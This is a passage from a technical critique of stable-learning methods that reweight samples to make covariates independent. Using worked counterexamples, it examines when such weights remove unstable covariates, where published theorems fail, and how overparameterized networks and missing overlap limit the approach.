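Step 4 requires E_w[V f(S)] = E_w[V] E_w[f(S)], where f is the function that generates the expected outcome. Zero covariance between S and V guarantees this only when f is linear. That is why V kept its coefficient of 0.383 under equal weights in the running example, although its covariance with S was zero.

*Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting*, by He, Shen and colleagues, proves that if a linear model omits a non-linear term g(S), least squares gives V a non-zero coefficient whenever V is uncorrelated with S but correlated with g(S).

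Proposition 1 of Kuang and colleagues (2020) assumes that the covariates are mutually independent with mean zero, and concludes that E[V g(S)] and E[VS] are both zero. But their algorithm penalizes only covariances. Property 1 guarantees that the learned weights make the covariates uncorrelated, which puts no limit on E[V g(S)].

They rely on experiments to show that the correlation between V and g(S) also fell. In one simulation, where the omitted term was S₁S₂S₃, their method cut the total error in the coefficients on V from 0.332 to 0.077 with 2,000 samples, but the error was still 0.078 with 4,000. This lack of improvement is what we would expect if some dependence remained that covariances cannot detect, though imperfect weights could also produce it. The simulation also favoured the method, because its sample selection tied an unstable covariate to the whole outcome function, including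 the linear part. Removing the linear correlation therefore removed some of the dependence on S₁S₂S₃ too. In the running example, V depends on S² alone, so there is no linear correlation to remove.

The method's rule for choosing among solutions makes the problem worse. Lemma 1 of the 2020 paper shows that weights formed from estimated densities, as in the independence formula, bring the covariance penalty to zero in large samples. Many other weightings do the same, so Kuang and colleagues add a penalty on the squared weights to obtain a unique solution. This added penalty favours the most even weights. In the running example, the mean squared weight is 1 for equal weights and 2.58 for independence weights. Minimizing the combined penalty therefore gives equal weights, and V keeps its coefficient in the regression.

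A later theorem by Yu and colleagues (2022) relaxes the need for exact independence when using the lasso, a regression that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets some of them to zero. Under its assumptions, the lasso selects the right covariates with high probability when the correlations between S and V are weak enough. One of these assumptions is that the omitted term is uncorrelated with the linear part of the outcome. The running example shows that the omitted term must also be uncorrelated with V. In that example, V and the omitted term, S² − 2/3, are both uncorrelated with S, but with enough data the lasso would still keep V.

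### Which higher moments would repair it

Suppose the omitted part of the outcome is a sum of known terms, such as S² or S₁S₂. V gets a coefficient of zero if the weights remove its covariance with S and with each of those terms. In the running example, S takes only three values, so every function of S is a combination of 1, S and S², and adding S² is enough.

For the general case, Kuang and colleagues wrote down an ideal objective in 2020 that requires

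E_w[Xⱼᵃ Xₖᵇ] = E_w[Xⱼᵃ] E_w[Xₖᵇ]

for every pair of covariates and all positive whole powers a and b. They called it infeasible and suggested that analysts add some higher moments, such as polynomial functions of the covariates. But even the full set of pairwise conditions would not be enough, as a small example shows.

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X₁X₂. Let V equal X₁X₂ with probability 0.9 and −X₁X₂ otherwise. Any two of X₁, X₂ and V are independent, since X₁ alone reveals nothing about X₁X₂. Equal weights therefore satisfy every pairwise condition, and least squares returns

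Ŷ = 0.8V.

The weighted regression selects the wrong covariates, giving both stable ones a coefficient of zero and the unstable one a large coefficient. Its mean squared error is 0.36 in training and rises to 2.92 in an environment where V equals X₁X₂ with probability 0.1.

The missing condition is E_w[V X₁X₂] = E_w[V] E_w[X₁X₂], which involves three covariates at once. The condition for the simulated term S₁S₂S₃ involves four. Ten covariates already have 285 powers and products of degree three or less, so an analyst who can't include them all must guess which ones matter.

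*Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (2020) instead selects a subset of the samples to match a fractional factorial design, an experimental plan that uses only some combinations of factor levels, arranged so that certain effects do not overlap. How well this protects against V depends on the plan. For example, the half-size plan for three two-level factors commonly sets the third factor equal to the product of the other two. If V is the third factor, every pair of factors is balanced, but V is indistinguishable from X₁X₂.

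Continuous covariates can be dependent even when their moments factorize. For the claim that factorizing moments imply independence, Kuang and colleagues cite *When does E(Xk·Yl)=E(Xk)·E(Yl) imply independence?*, in which Bisgaard and Sasvári (2006) look for conditions under which the implication holds and conditions under which it fails. In *Conditional Moments and Independence*, de Paula constructs two dependent variables for which knowing either one changes none of the moments of the other. The construction uses a distribution that its moments do not determine. The moments of bounded covariates do determine their distribution, so clipping extreme values or grouping values into bins, as Kuang and colleagues suggest, is enough to avoid the problem.

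### When stable covariates get zero too

According to Theorem 5.2, each covariate in the minimal stable variable set has a non-zero coefficient under at least one weighting with independent covariates and weighted means of zero. Even if this were true, it would not guarantee a non-zero coefficient under the weights an analyst actually uses, and the weighting could differ for each stable covariate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a stable covariate may be linearly uncorrelated with Y after weighting, and call such cases very rare.

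A squared term shows how the regression can drop a covariate that determines the outcome. Let S be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let Y = S². The usual independence weights keep these frequencies, so the coefficient on S is E[S³]/E[S²] = 0, although S determines Y completely. Other weights can give S a nonzero coefficient. If they change the four frequencies to 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, the mean is still zero, but E_w[S³] is 1.2 and E_w[S²] is 2.2, so the coefficient is 0.545. Theorem 5.2 is correct in this case, but the usual weights still fail to detect S.

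If S can only be −1, 0 or 1, no permitted weighting works. S³ equals S at all three values, so E_w[S·S²] = E_w[S] = 0. This already contradicts the theorem, but one could blame it on a covariate with so few values. The product Y = X₁X₂ removes that excuse. Under any weights that make X₁ and X₂ independent with means of zero,

E_w[X₁Y] = E_w[X₁²X₂] = E_w[X₁²] E_w[X₂] = 0,

and the same calculation gives E_w[X₂Y] = 0. This holds whether the covariates are coin flips, normal variables or anything else with enough finite moments. Both covariates are in the minimal stable variable set, and both get a coefficient of zero under every weighting in the theorem's class.

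The proof of Theorem 5.2 goes wrong because it constructs a weighting outside that class. It first chooses independent distributions for the other covariates so that h(xᵢ), the average of m over those covariates, still varies with xᵢ. Then it chooses a distribution for Xᵢ under which h(Xᵢ) is correlated with Xᵢ. For the product, h(x₁) = x₁E_w[X₂], which varies with x₁ only if X₂ has a non-zero mean, and the class excludes non-zero means. The proof then computes the coefficient as a covariance divided by a variance. With non-zero means, that formula is correct only for a regression with an intercept, and the paper's regression has none.

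Both problems disappear if the analyst drops the mean-zero condition and fits an intercept. Theorem 5.1 still holds, since step 5 works with an intercept. Theorem 5.2 becomes true, which is easy to see when the covariates take finitely many values. If Xᵢ is in the minimal stable variable set, there are two combinations of covariate values that differ only in Xᵢ and have different expected outcomes. The analyst can choose independent frequencies that put nearly all the weight on those two combinations. The regression is then close to a line through two points at different heights, so its slope on Xᵢ is not zero. For Y = X₁X₂, the coefficients are E_w[X₂] on X₁ and E_w[X₁] on X₂, so both are non-zero when neither mean is zero. Subtracting the weighted means from the covariates after choosing the weights gives the same slopes as fitting an intercept.

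The repaired theorem also implies that stable covariates rarely get a zero coefficient. When the covariates take finitely many values, the weighted covariance of Xᵢ and Y is a polynomial in the frequencies of each covariate's values. The two-point argument shows that this polynomial is non-zero for some frequencies, so the set of frequencies that make it zero has zero volume. If an analyst picked the frequencies at random, every stable covariate would get a non-zero coefficient with probability one.

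But the usual weights keep the frequencies of the training data rather than picking them at random, and evenly split groups and symmetric measurements are common in such data. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points in carriers of a gene variant and lowers it by 20 points in everyone else. If treatment is independent of carrier status after weighting, the drug's coefficient is zero when half the patients are carriers and 8 points when 70% are. The 2018 weights of Kuang and colleagues go further and split every binary covariate evenly, whatever its frequency in the original data. If Y is 1 when exactly one of two covariates is 1, those weights leave both covariates uncorrelated with Y. Their claim that only stable covariates correlate with Y after weighting is still correct, but some stable covariates do not correlate with Y either.

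Theorem 5.2 appears to have no published correction. Yu et al. (2022) and Yu et al. (2025) both define independence weights without the mean-zero condition, but neither paper mentions Theorem 5.2 where it introduces the definition. Both cite only the result that unstable covariates get zero coefficients. The 2022 lasso theorem avoids the problem by assuming that every stable covariate has a non-zero linear coefficient.

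The simulations by Xu and colleagues do not test the weak case either. Each of their five stable covariates has its own linear term, with a coefficient between 1/3 and 1 in absolute value, in addition to any non-linear effect. Good results in these simulations therefore provide little evidence about covariates that matter only through a square or an interaction.

### What to do about a zero coefficient

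By Theorem 5.1, a non-zero coefficient shows that a covariate is stable if the weights are exact and the regression includes an intercept. A zero coefficient can mean that the covariate is unstable, or that it is stable and its effects cancel on average. The example with Y = X₁X₂ shows how an analyst can tell these two cases apart. All four regressions below include an intercept.

| Regression | X₁ | X₂ | V | X₁X₂ |
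|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | not included |
| Independence weights, original frequencies | 0 | 0 | 0 | not included |
| Independence weights, X₁ = 1 in 70% and X₂ = 1 in 75% of the data | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | not included |
| Independence weights, original frequencies, product added | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With independence weights and the original frequencies, the regression drops V and keeps no other covariate in its place. The fitted model predicts 0 for every sample, so it has no predictive value, though it is perfectly stable, with a mean squared error of 1 in every environment.

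One remedy is to try several weightings. The analyst doesn't need to learn new weights, because multiplying independence weights by a positive function of a single covariate keeps the covariates independent. To get the frequencies in the third regression, the analyst multiplies the weights by 1.4 where X₁ is 1 and 0.6 where it is −1, then by 1.5 where X₂ is 1 and 0.5 where it is −1. The coefficients of X₁ and X₂ become nonzero under this reweighting, while V's coefficient stays zero under all such changes. The estimates also become noisier, because the effective sample size, which is the number of samples divided by the mean squared weight, falls from 36% of the actual number to 25%.

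Each weighting needs its own regression, because averaging weightings can make covariates correlated again if their means differ between weightings. In their 2025 paper, Yu and colleagues average several sets of weights to reduce variance, and one of their proofs covers the case where each set holds every covariance and every mean at zero. Suppose instead that two covariates take the values 1 and −1 and are independent under each of two weightings. Both equal 1 with probability 0.9 under the first weighting and 0.1 under the second. Under the average of the two weightings, their covariance is 0.64.

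He and colleagues also compare coefficients across many weightings, but they treat the covariates whose coefficients vary least as stable. Their random weights leave S and V dependent, whereas under independence weights the coefficients of the unstable covariates stay fixed at zero. The paper's theorem assumes that the weightings do not change the covariates' second moments, and that E_w[V g(S)] varies more across weightings than E_w[S g(S)]. For standardized S and V with correlation ρ, the variance of V's coefficient then exceeds that of S's by the difference between the variances of those two expectations, divided by 1 − ρ². The second assumption is therefore equivalent to the theorem's conclusion that V's coefficient varies more, and an analyst who doesn't know which covariate is S cannot check it.

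The other remedy is to add squares and products of the covariates to the weighted regression. Theorem 5.1 extends to this larger model, provided that any product involving V, such as S₁V, comes with its other factor S₁ as a separate column. Averaging any fitted function over V cannot raise the error, because V is independent of S in the weighted data and the averaging removes only variation unrelated to the expected outcome. The averaged function still belongs to the model, so the best fit gives every term involving V a coefficient of zero, unless some columns duplicate one another. The analyst then keeps each covariate that appears in any term with a non-zero coefficient. For ten covariates, adding all squares and pairwise products brings the total to 65 columns, and the model still could not represent an outcome such as X₁X₂X₃.

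When in doubt, keeping a covariate is usually safer than dropping it. If the analyst drops X₁, the best prediction of Y from X₂ and V is 0.8V, so losing a stable covariate makes the unstable one useful again. In a flexible model that keeps all the stable covariates, also keeping an unstable one adds only some estimation error.

The regression that identifies the stable covariates may predict badly. The third regression in the table, Ŷ = −0.2 + 0.5X₁ + 0.4X₂, has a mean squared error of 1.45 on the original data, which is worse than always predicting 0. It is useful for showing that X₁ and X₂ belong in the model. A second model that estimates a separate mean for each of the four combinations of their values then predicts Y without error, regardless of V.

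## Checking whether weights can change the fitted model

Independence weights can change a fitted model only if the model is misspecified. If the model class contains the true expected outcome, the fitted model converges to the same function under any positive weights that depend only on X, so decorrelation doesn't help when there is enough data. Even some misspecified models give the same fit with or without the weights.

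### Why a correct model is unaffected

The earlier decomposition of squared error still holds with weights. With m(x) = E[Y|X = x] as before, any prediction function g and any positive weights w(X) satisfy

E[w(X)(Y − g(X))²] = E[w(X)(Y − m(X))²] + E[w(X)(m(X) − g(X))²].

The first term on the right doesn't depend on g, and the second is zero only if g equals m wherever X occurs, so m is the minimiser for any choice of weights. If the model class does not contain m, the second term cannot reach zero, and the weights determine where the model should be accurate and where it can be less accurate.

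The running example, with Y = S + S², shows the possible outcomes. Each model below includes an intercept, and the sample is very large.

| Terms in the model | Fit with equal weights | Fit with independence weights |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.667 + S | 0.667 + S |
| S, V | 0.565 + S + 0.383V | 0.667 + S |
| S, S², V | S + S² | S + S² |

The model with S² is correct, so it gives V a coefficient of zero even without weights. The model with S alone is misspecified, but independence weights don't change the distribution of S, so they don't change the fit. The weights change the fit only for the model with S and V.

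The same holds for binary outcomes under cross-entropy, but not for weights that depend on Y, which change the expected outcome itself.

Statisticians knew long before stable learning that reweighting the covariates can change the fitted model when that model is misspecified. White pointed out in 1980 that when the true relation is not linear, the line that least squares finds depends on how the covariates are distributed. Shimodaira's 2000 paper showed that weighting by the density ratio is the right correction in large samples if the model is misspecified, while the unweighted fit is better if the model is correct. In 2014 Wen, Yu and Greiner found that the need to reweight for covariate shift depends on whether the model class is correct. Buja and colleagues, in *Models as Approximations*, turned the idea into a diagnostic that involves refitting the model under different weights on the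 covariates and checking whether the coefficients change.

Before relying on decorrelation, an analyst can compare the weighted and unweighted coefficients. If they differ by more than sampling error, the model is misspecified and the weights are affecting it. If they agree, the model may be correct, or it may be misspecified in a way these weights do not affect, as in the first row of the table. Agreement therefore doesn't show that the model is safe under other shifts.

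Regularisation can also make a model misspecified in practice, even when every necessary term is available. Kuang and colleagues noted in 2018 that when many covariates affect the outcome and data are limited, the lasso leaves some of them out. The coefficients of the covariates it keeps then depend on how those covariates correlate with the ones it dropped.

### How an omitted term reaches the unstable covariates

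Suppose the true outcome is Y = βS + g(S) + noise, and the analyst fits a linear model that omits g(S). Kuang and colleagues gave the least-squares coefficients in 2020 as a pair of equations, one for S and one for V, each containing the other's coefficient. For a single S and a single V, both with mean zero, solving the pair gives

b_V = (E[S²] E[V g(S)] − E[SV] E[S g(S)]) / (E[S²] E[V²] − E[SV]²).

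The true coefficient of V is zero, so b_V is entirely error. This error can come from a direct association between V and the omitted term, and from an indirect one through S, which correlates with both. The running example has only the direct association.

Correlation among the covariates is a problem for the large-sample fit only when the model is also misspecified. If the model omits nothing, g is zero and so is b_V, however strongly S and V correlate. Kuang and colleagues therefore made too strong a claim when they wrote that the estimate will be biased if V is correlated with either g(S) or S.

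If S and V also have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the formula becomes

b_V = (E[V g(S)] − ρ E[S g(S)]) / (1 − ρ²).

A strong correlation makes the denominator small, which magnifies any nonzero numerator. At ρ = 0.9 the denominator is 0.19, so a numerator of 0.02 produces a coefficient of 0.105. Independence weights set both parts of the numerator to zero.

The numerator can also be zero without weights. If the average of V at each value of S is a linear function of S, it equals ρS, so E[V g(S)] equals ρE[S g(S)] for every function g and the two parts cancel. Jointly normal covariates have this property. Least squares then gives V a coefficient of zero even though the model is misspecified and V is strongly correlated with S. V gets a nonzero coefficient only if its average follows a curve in S that resembles the omitted term. In the running example, the average of V is 0.8 when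 S is 1 or −1, and −0.8 when S is 0.

The simulations by Xu and colleagues create a curved relationship between the covariates S and V. V starts out independent of S, and each sample is then kept with a probability that falls as V moves away from the outcome function f(S). At a selection strength of 2.5, a sample is kept with probability 0.4 if its V is 0.1 from f(S), and with probability 0.01 if the distance is 0.5. The remaining values of V therefore follow f(S), including its curved part. An analyst whose covariates are related roughly linearly should expect a smaller benefit from weighting than these simulations show.

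### How far misspecification can move the slopes

The formula for b_V requires knowing g. Shen and colleagues instead bound the damage using only the size of the omitted part. They write the outcome as

Y = β₀ + β·X + b(X) + noise, with |b(x)| ≤ δ for every x.

Let γ² be the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of X, which is the smallest variance of any linear combination of the covariates whose squared coefficients sum to 1. Even with unlimited data, b(X) shifts the vector of least-squares slopes by at most δ/γ, according to their Proposition 1.

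The proof is short. Let Δ be the shift in the slopes and X̃ the covariates minus their means. The function Δ·X̃ is the best linear approximation to b(X), apart from a constant, so its mean square cannot exceed that of b(X). Therefore

γ²‖Δ‖² ≤ E[(Δ·X̃)²] ≤ E[b(X)²] ≤ δ².

Taking square roots gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ/γ. The proposition as stated also covers the intercept, which raises the bound to 2δ/γ + δ and requires every covariate vector to have length at most 1. The bound on the slopes holds without that restriction. The restriction would also keep decorrelation from raising γ² above 1/p for p covariates, because the eigenvalues would sum to at most 1. The bound is easier to interpret for standardised covariates, where full decorrelation makes γ equal to 1.

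If two standardised covariates have correlation 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 1.9 and 0.1, so γ is √0.1 ≈ 0.316 and the slopes can shift by up to 0.1/0.316 ≈ 0.316. After decorrelation both eigenvalues are 1 and the bound falls to 0.1. The small eigenvalue belongs to the difference X₁ − X₂, which barely varies in training. The fit can therefore put a large coefficient on the difference with little effect on the training error, but that coefficient affects predictions more when the covariates differ more than they did in training.

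For normal covariates, the most damaging omitted term of this size is 0.1 when X₁ is larger than X₂ and −0.1 when it is smaller. Least squares then overestimates the slope on X₁ by 0.178 and underestimates the slope on X₂ by the same amount, a total shift of 0.252. With independence weights each slope is off by 0.056, a total of 0.080. The mean squared errors below leave out the noise and assume unlimited data:

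| Fit | Correlation 0.9, as in training | Correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.0036 | 0.0755 |
| Independence weights | 0.0066 | 0.0045 |

The weights almost double the small error in training and cut the error after the reversal by a factor of about 17.

Both covariates in this example are stable, because the omitted term depends on both. Decorrelation still helps even though there is no V to remove, because Shen and colleagues aim to estimate slopes accurately, not to select covariates. They also allow b(X) to change between environments, as long as it stays within δ.

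Their bound, δ/γ, is of little use for selection, because a small value limits the size of V's coefficient without making it zero. The bound depends on the covariates only through their variances and covariances, so it cannot distinguish uncorrelated covariates from independent ones. In the running example, the outcome is 0.5 + S plus a remainder S² − 0.5, which is never larger than 0.5 in size. S and V have zero covariance, and the smaller of their variances is 2/3, so the bound is 0.5/√(2/3) = 0.612. Independence weights preserve both variances and the zero covariance, so the bound stays at 0.612 even though the coefficient on V falls from 0.383 to zero.

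The distinction also matters for logistic regression. Shen and colleagues approximate its loss by weighted least squares, in which each sample has a weight of p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability from an initial fit. To decorrelate the covariates under the combined weights, they divide the independence weights by p(1 − p). This multiplies the weight of a sample with p = 0.99 by 101 and that of a sample with p = 0.5 by 4. They suggest ignoring samples that the initial fit predicts with high confidence. But if the initial fit uses V, then p depends on V, and dividing by p(1 − p) makes S and V dependent again in the weighted data used to fit the logistic regression. An analyst who wants to select covariates should use the independence weights unchanged.

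### Networks that fit the training data exactly

A neural network can often fit every training outcome exactly, noise included. The weighted training error Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² is then zero for any positive weights. Many functions achieve this, and changing the weights does not make one fit better than another. The function that training finds depends on the starting parameters and how the optimiser updates them.

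A network that fits a finite sample exactly may rely heavily on V, and the weights cannot correct this. A correct model fitted to enough data avoids the problem because it learns m(x), which does not involve V.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that weighting the samples can leave the fitted model unchanged when a linear model has more parameters than samples. Each step of gradient descent on squared error adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the coefficients. If the training inputs are linearly independent, only one set of coefficients reachable by such steps fits every sample. The weights change the path and speed of training, but any weighting that drives the training error to zero ends at those coefficients.

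Suppose the true rule is Y = S, and there are two unstable covariates, V₁ and V₂. One training sample has S = 1, V₁ = 1, V₂ = 0 and Y = 1. The other has S = −1, V₁ = 0, V₂ = 1 and Y = −1. Starting from zero, gradient descent converges to

Ŷ = 0.667S + 0.333V₁ − 0.333V₂.

It does so whether the two samples have equal weights or one has a hundred times the weight of the other. Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 coefficients on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, training with fixed sample weights, and training with sample weights that kept changing all converged to the same coefficients.

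The result extends to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. With squared error, a small enough learning rate and weights that settle at positive values, the gap between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions shrinks to zero as the width grows. A penalty on the size of the parameters can preserve an effect of the weights, but only if it is strong enough to make the training fit noticeably worse, so that the network no longer fits the data exactly.

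For classification the mechanism is slightly different, since cross-entropy keeps falling as the parameters grow and never reaches zero. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analysed this case in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin between them, with or without weights, because that boundary depends on where the training points lie and not on how they are weighted.

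The theory followed experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that a network called dogs no longer followed the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with identical weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weights by a factor of thousands mattered no more than changing the random seed. (The first figure has an advantage, because each model in it was a majority vote over nine networks.)

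More recent work supports the distinction between early and late training. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same fading effect on synthetic data and on photographs. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain what the weights do before their effect fades. They trained a network on four kinds of digit, two with 100 samples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits from each other by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other at step 183. With weights, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without weights ends at the same solution.

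These experiments weighted examples by class, whereas independence weights depend on the covariates, so the timings do not carry over to decorrelation. The end point does carry over, at least under squared error, because the theorems of Zhai and colleagues hold for any positive weights.

Weights keep their influence when the network does not fit the training data exactly. Stopping training early is one way to prevent an exact fit. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty on the parameters and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training, restored part of the weights' effect, while dropout, which switches off random units, did not. They objected that the strength of the weighting then depends on an unrelated setting. Doubling the L2 penalty, for example, also changes how much the decorrelation weights affect the fitted model, and there is no rule for choosing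 the right amount.

Another option is to freeze the network's learned features and refit only its final layer, which has far fewer parameters. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies this case, where the number of parameters is often of the same order as the number of samples. Weights still affect the fit, but the best weights depend on the ratio of parameters to samples, so weights derived for unlimited data need adjusting.

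To test whether the weights change the fitted model, the analyst can train several networks with independence weights and several without, changing only the random seed within each group. If predictions differ no more between the groups than within them, the weights had no detectable effect, and any stability the network shows must come from something else.

### Learned features that mix S and V

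Even if the weights affect a network, they may decorrelate the wrong quantities. The theorem that unstable covariates get a coefficient of zero applies to the variables that enter the regression. In a network, those variables are learned features, and a single feature can combine stable and unstable information.

Let a network learn the features

Z₁ = S + V and Z₂ = S − V,

and suppose the expected outcome is S. Since S = (Z₁ + Z₂)/2, the expected outcome depends on both features. If every combination of feature values can occur, the minimal stable variable set among the features is {Z₁, Z₂}. The theorem removes neither, and V remains present in both.

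Decorrelating these features can also leave the correlation between S and V unchanged. The covariance of Z₁ and Z₂ is Var(S) − Var(V), which is zero when S and V have equal variances. If S and V are jointly normal with equal variances and correlation 0.9, Z₁ and Z₂ are already independent, so the independence weights all equal 1 and S and V keep their correlation of 0.9.

Mixing is harmless if the final layer is correctly specified. For Y = S, a linear final layer learns 0.5Z₁ + 0.5Z₂, in which V cancels. The problem returns with misspecification. Let Y = S + S², and let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent with mean 0 and variance 2. Suppose Z₁ is skewed, with E[Z₁³] = 2, and Z₂ is symmetric. The least-squares fit is

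Ŷ = 1 + 0.75Z₁ + 0.5Z₂ = 1 + 1.25S + 0.25V.

The features are independent, but the predictor still uses V. Weights that made S and V independent would have given V a coefficient of zero, but a method that receives only Z₁ and Z₂ has no basis for choosing those weights.

StableNet, the method introduced in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, alternates between training an image classifier on weighted samples and choosing sample weights that reduce the dependence between every pair of the classifier's learned features. It measures dependence through covariances between random cosine functions of the features. It also stores features and sample weights from earlier batches so the new weights depend on more than the current batch.

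The paper assumes that the features divide into relevant ones, such as those of a dog, and irrelevant ones, such as those of the water around it. It decorrelates all of them because the data do not label which are which. Its only proposition is the known result that two variables are independent exactly when a certain operator, built from the covariances of a rich enough family of functions, is zero. This justifies the measure of dependence, but does not show that training produces separate features for dogs and water, or that the resulting classifier ignores the water. According to the paper's appendix, the method does not aim to disentangle the features, and the weights do not change what the features mean.

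StableNet also falls short of the criterion, because its default of five random functions per feature can miss some forms of dependence, and because it checks features only in pairs, which does not guarantee mutual independence. The weights can still change the fitted networks, since training uses an L2 penalty and, on three of the four benchmarks, only 30 passes through the data. Any gains are therefore evidence about those networks and images, and don't follow from the theorem about weighted least squares.

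In the 2018 method of Kuang and colleagues, an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, turns the covariates into a shorter list of features. The weights balance each original covariate against the compressed version of the others, and a logistic regression predicts the outcome from the compressed features. Balancing the original covariates instead of the learned features avoids part of the problem with Z₁ and Z₂. If the weights make S and V independent, a linear regression on S + V and S − V gives the same predictions as one on S and V, so the predictions do not depend on V.

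Compression can also prevent the regression from using S without V, even when the weights make the two independent. Suppose the encoder keeps only Z₁ = S + V, the weights make S and V independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the expected outcome is S. The best linear prediction from Z₁ is then 0.5S + 0.5V. Balancing against compressed covariates is also a weaker requirement than balancing against the originals, because it allows any imbalance that the encoder discards. The method limits this by requiring the encoder to reconstruct the covariates reasonably well.

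The proof that weighting makes V independent of Y covers only the version without the autoencoder. Kuang and colleagues state that the same properties hold with the autoencoder, citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which some map into fewer dimensions approximately preserves the distances between points. The lemma does not establish that a trained autoencoder is such a map. Preserving distances also does not separate S from V, since Z₁ and Z₂ preserve all distances between values of (S, V) up to a constant factor.

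The paper also proves a bound on the expected loss of the fitted model, with a term for any imbalance that remains after weighting. The bound applies to a distribution with independent covariates and compares the fitted model with the best one that the same architecture allows. If every model in that architecture has to use V, so does the best one, and the bound can be small while the predictor remains unstable.

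For tabular data, an analyst can avoid features that mix stable and unstable information by selecting among the original covariates before training a network. This does not work for images, because a single pixel is neither stable nor unstable. The guarantee for images therefore needs the extra assumption that each learned feature carries only stable or only unstable information. One way to test this assumption is to paste the same object onto different backgrounds and check whether the features that respond to the object stay the same.

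## Checking that independence weights exist and can be learned

The proof that unstable covariates get a coefficient of zero assumes there are weights that make the covariates independent. Such weights exist only under overlap, which means that any values the covariates can take separately can also occur together. Even with overlap, a few samples may carry so much of the weight that the regression effectively has too little data.

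### Why independence requires overlap

Suppose a hospital records each patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. The data contain men and pregnant patients but no pregnant men, so the weighted probability of a pregnant man is zero whatever the weights. If sex and pregnancy were independent after weighting, that probability would equal the weighted share of men times the weighted share of pregnant patients. Independence weights must be positive everywhere, so both shares would be above zero and their product could not be zero. Therefore no independence weights exist for these data. The same argument applies to any combination of covariate values that never occurs, if each of the values occurs separately.

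An analyst who allows zero weights can avoid this by dropping all the men. Sex is then constant and so independent of everything, but the regression gives no information about it. More generally, weighting can produce any distribution whose combinations of values all occur in the data. *proxymate* (2026), on correcting proxy estimates, states positivity in this one-sided form, requiring the sample to cover every point that the target distribution covers. An analyst can therefore restore overlap by keeping only a range of values in which every combination occurs, but the selected covariates are then correct only for that range.

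For binary covariates, Kuang and colleagues stated the condition in 2018 one covariate at a time: given any values of the others, each covariate must have a positive probability of being 0 and of being 1. Their Lemma 1 shows that all 2^p combinations of p covariates then have positive probability. If one combination has positive probability, so does any combination that differs from it in a single covariate, and changing one covariate at a time can reach every other combination.

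One experiment on advertising data screened for overlap by keeping only covariates that equal 1 for between 20% and 80% of users. This removes very lopsided covariates, but two identical covariates that equal 1 for half of users would both pass, so a check for overlap has to look at combinations of covariate values.

### What the existence theorems guarantee

Theorem 2 in the 2018 paper covers binary covariates. If the number of covariates is fixed and overlap holds, the weights 1/P(x) bring the balancing objective to zero as the sample grows. Using observed frequencies instead of P(x) gives exact balance in a finite sample, but only if every combination of covariate values appears in it.

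In 2020 Kuang and colleagues extended the result to continuous covariates. They state in Lemma 1 that some non-negative weights bring every weighted covariance to zero in the limit, and that the independence formula with estimated densities gives one such set of weights.

The first half of the lemma is trivially true because if one sample gets all the weight, no covariate varies and every covariance is zero. The second half needs overlap, which the lemma doesn't mention. If X₂ is an exact copy of X₁ and both are 1 or −1 with equal frequency, the ratio is (1/2 · 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/2 for every sample, so the weights are equal and the correlation stays at 1.

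The 2020 paper adds two penalties to single out one solution. The first is λ₃ times the mean squared weight, and the second is λ₄ times the squared gap between the mean weight and 1. According to the paper's Theorem 1, the solution is unique if covariates and weights are bounded, λ₃n is much larger than p² + λ₄, and p² is much larger than both λ₃ and λ₄.

This is not true in general. Suppose two covariates each take the values 1 and −1 equally often and agree in 90% of 100,000 samples. With λ₃ = 0.001 and λ₄ = 0.1, the best weights put about 79% of the total on samples where both covariates are 1, 1% on samples where both are −1, and 10% on each of the mixed combinations. Swapping the roles of 1 and −1 gives a second solution with exactly the same score. Both solutions make the covariates almost independent, so either works if the regression has an intercept. Averaging the two would make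 the covariates correlated again, because the covariates' weighted means differ between the solutions.

Shen and colleagues assume more than overlap. Their Proposition 2 targets the uniform distribution over all combinations of covariate values, and requires the ratio of the uniform density to the training density to lie between two positive constants. The upper bound is the demanding part, because it requires the training data to have at least some minimum density in every region of the covariate space. Under this assumption, a large enough sample has weights within fixed bounds that make every covariance as small as desired, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The printed formula divides the weighted covariance by n one time too many, which would make the claim true even for equal weights. The proof supports the version without the extra division.

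### Empty cells in finite samples

Overlap in the population doesn't guarantee overlap in the sample. Ten binary covariates have 1,024 possible combinations, or cells. Suppose 100 of these cells are empty and each of the others gets the same total weight. Lemma 5 of the 2018 paper gives the resulting imbalance, which is the largest gap between the weighted share of samples with Xₖ = 1 among those with Xⱼ = 1 and the same share among those with Xⱼ = 0. For m empty cells, up to a quarter of the total, the formula is

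α = 2^(p−2) / (2^(p−1) − m) − 1/2,

which here is 256/412 − 1/2, or about 0.12.

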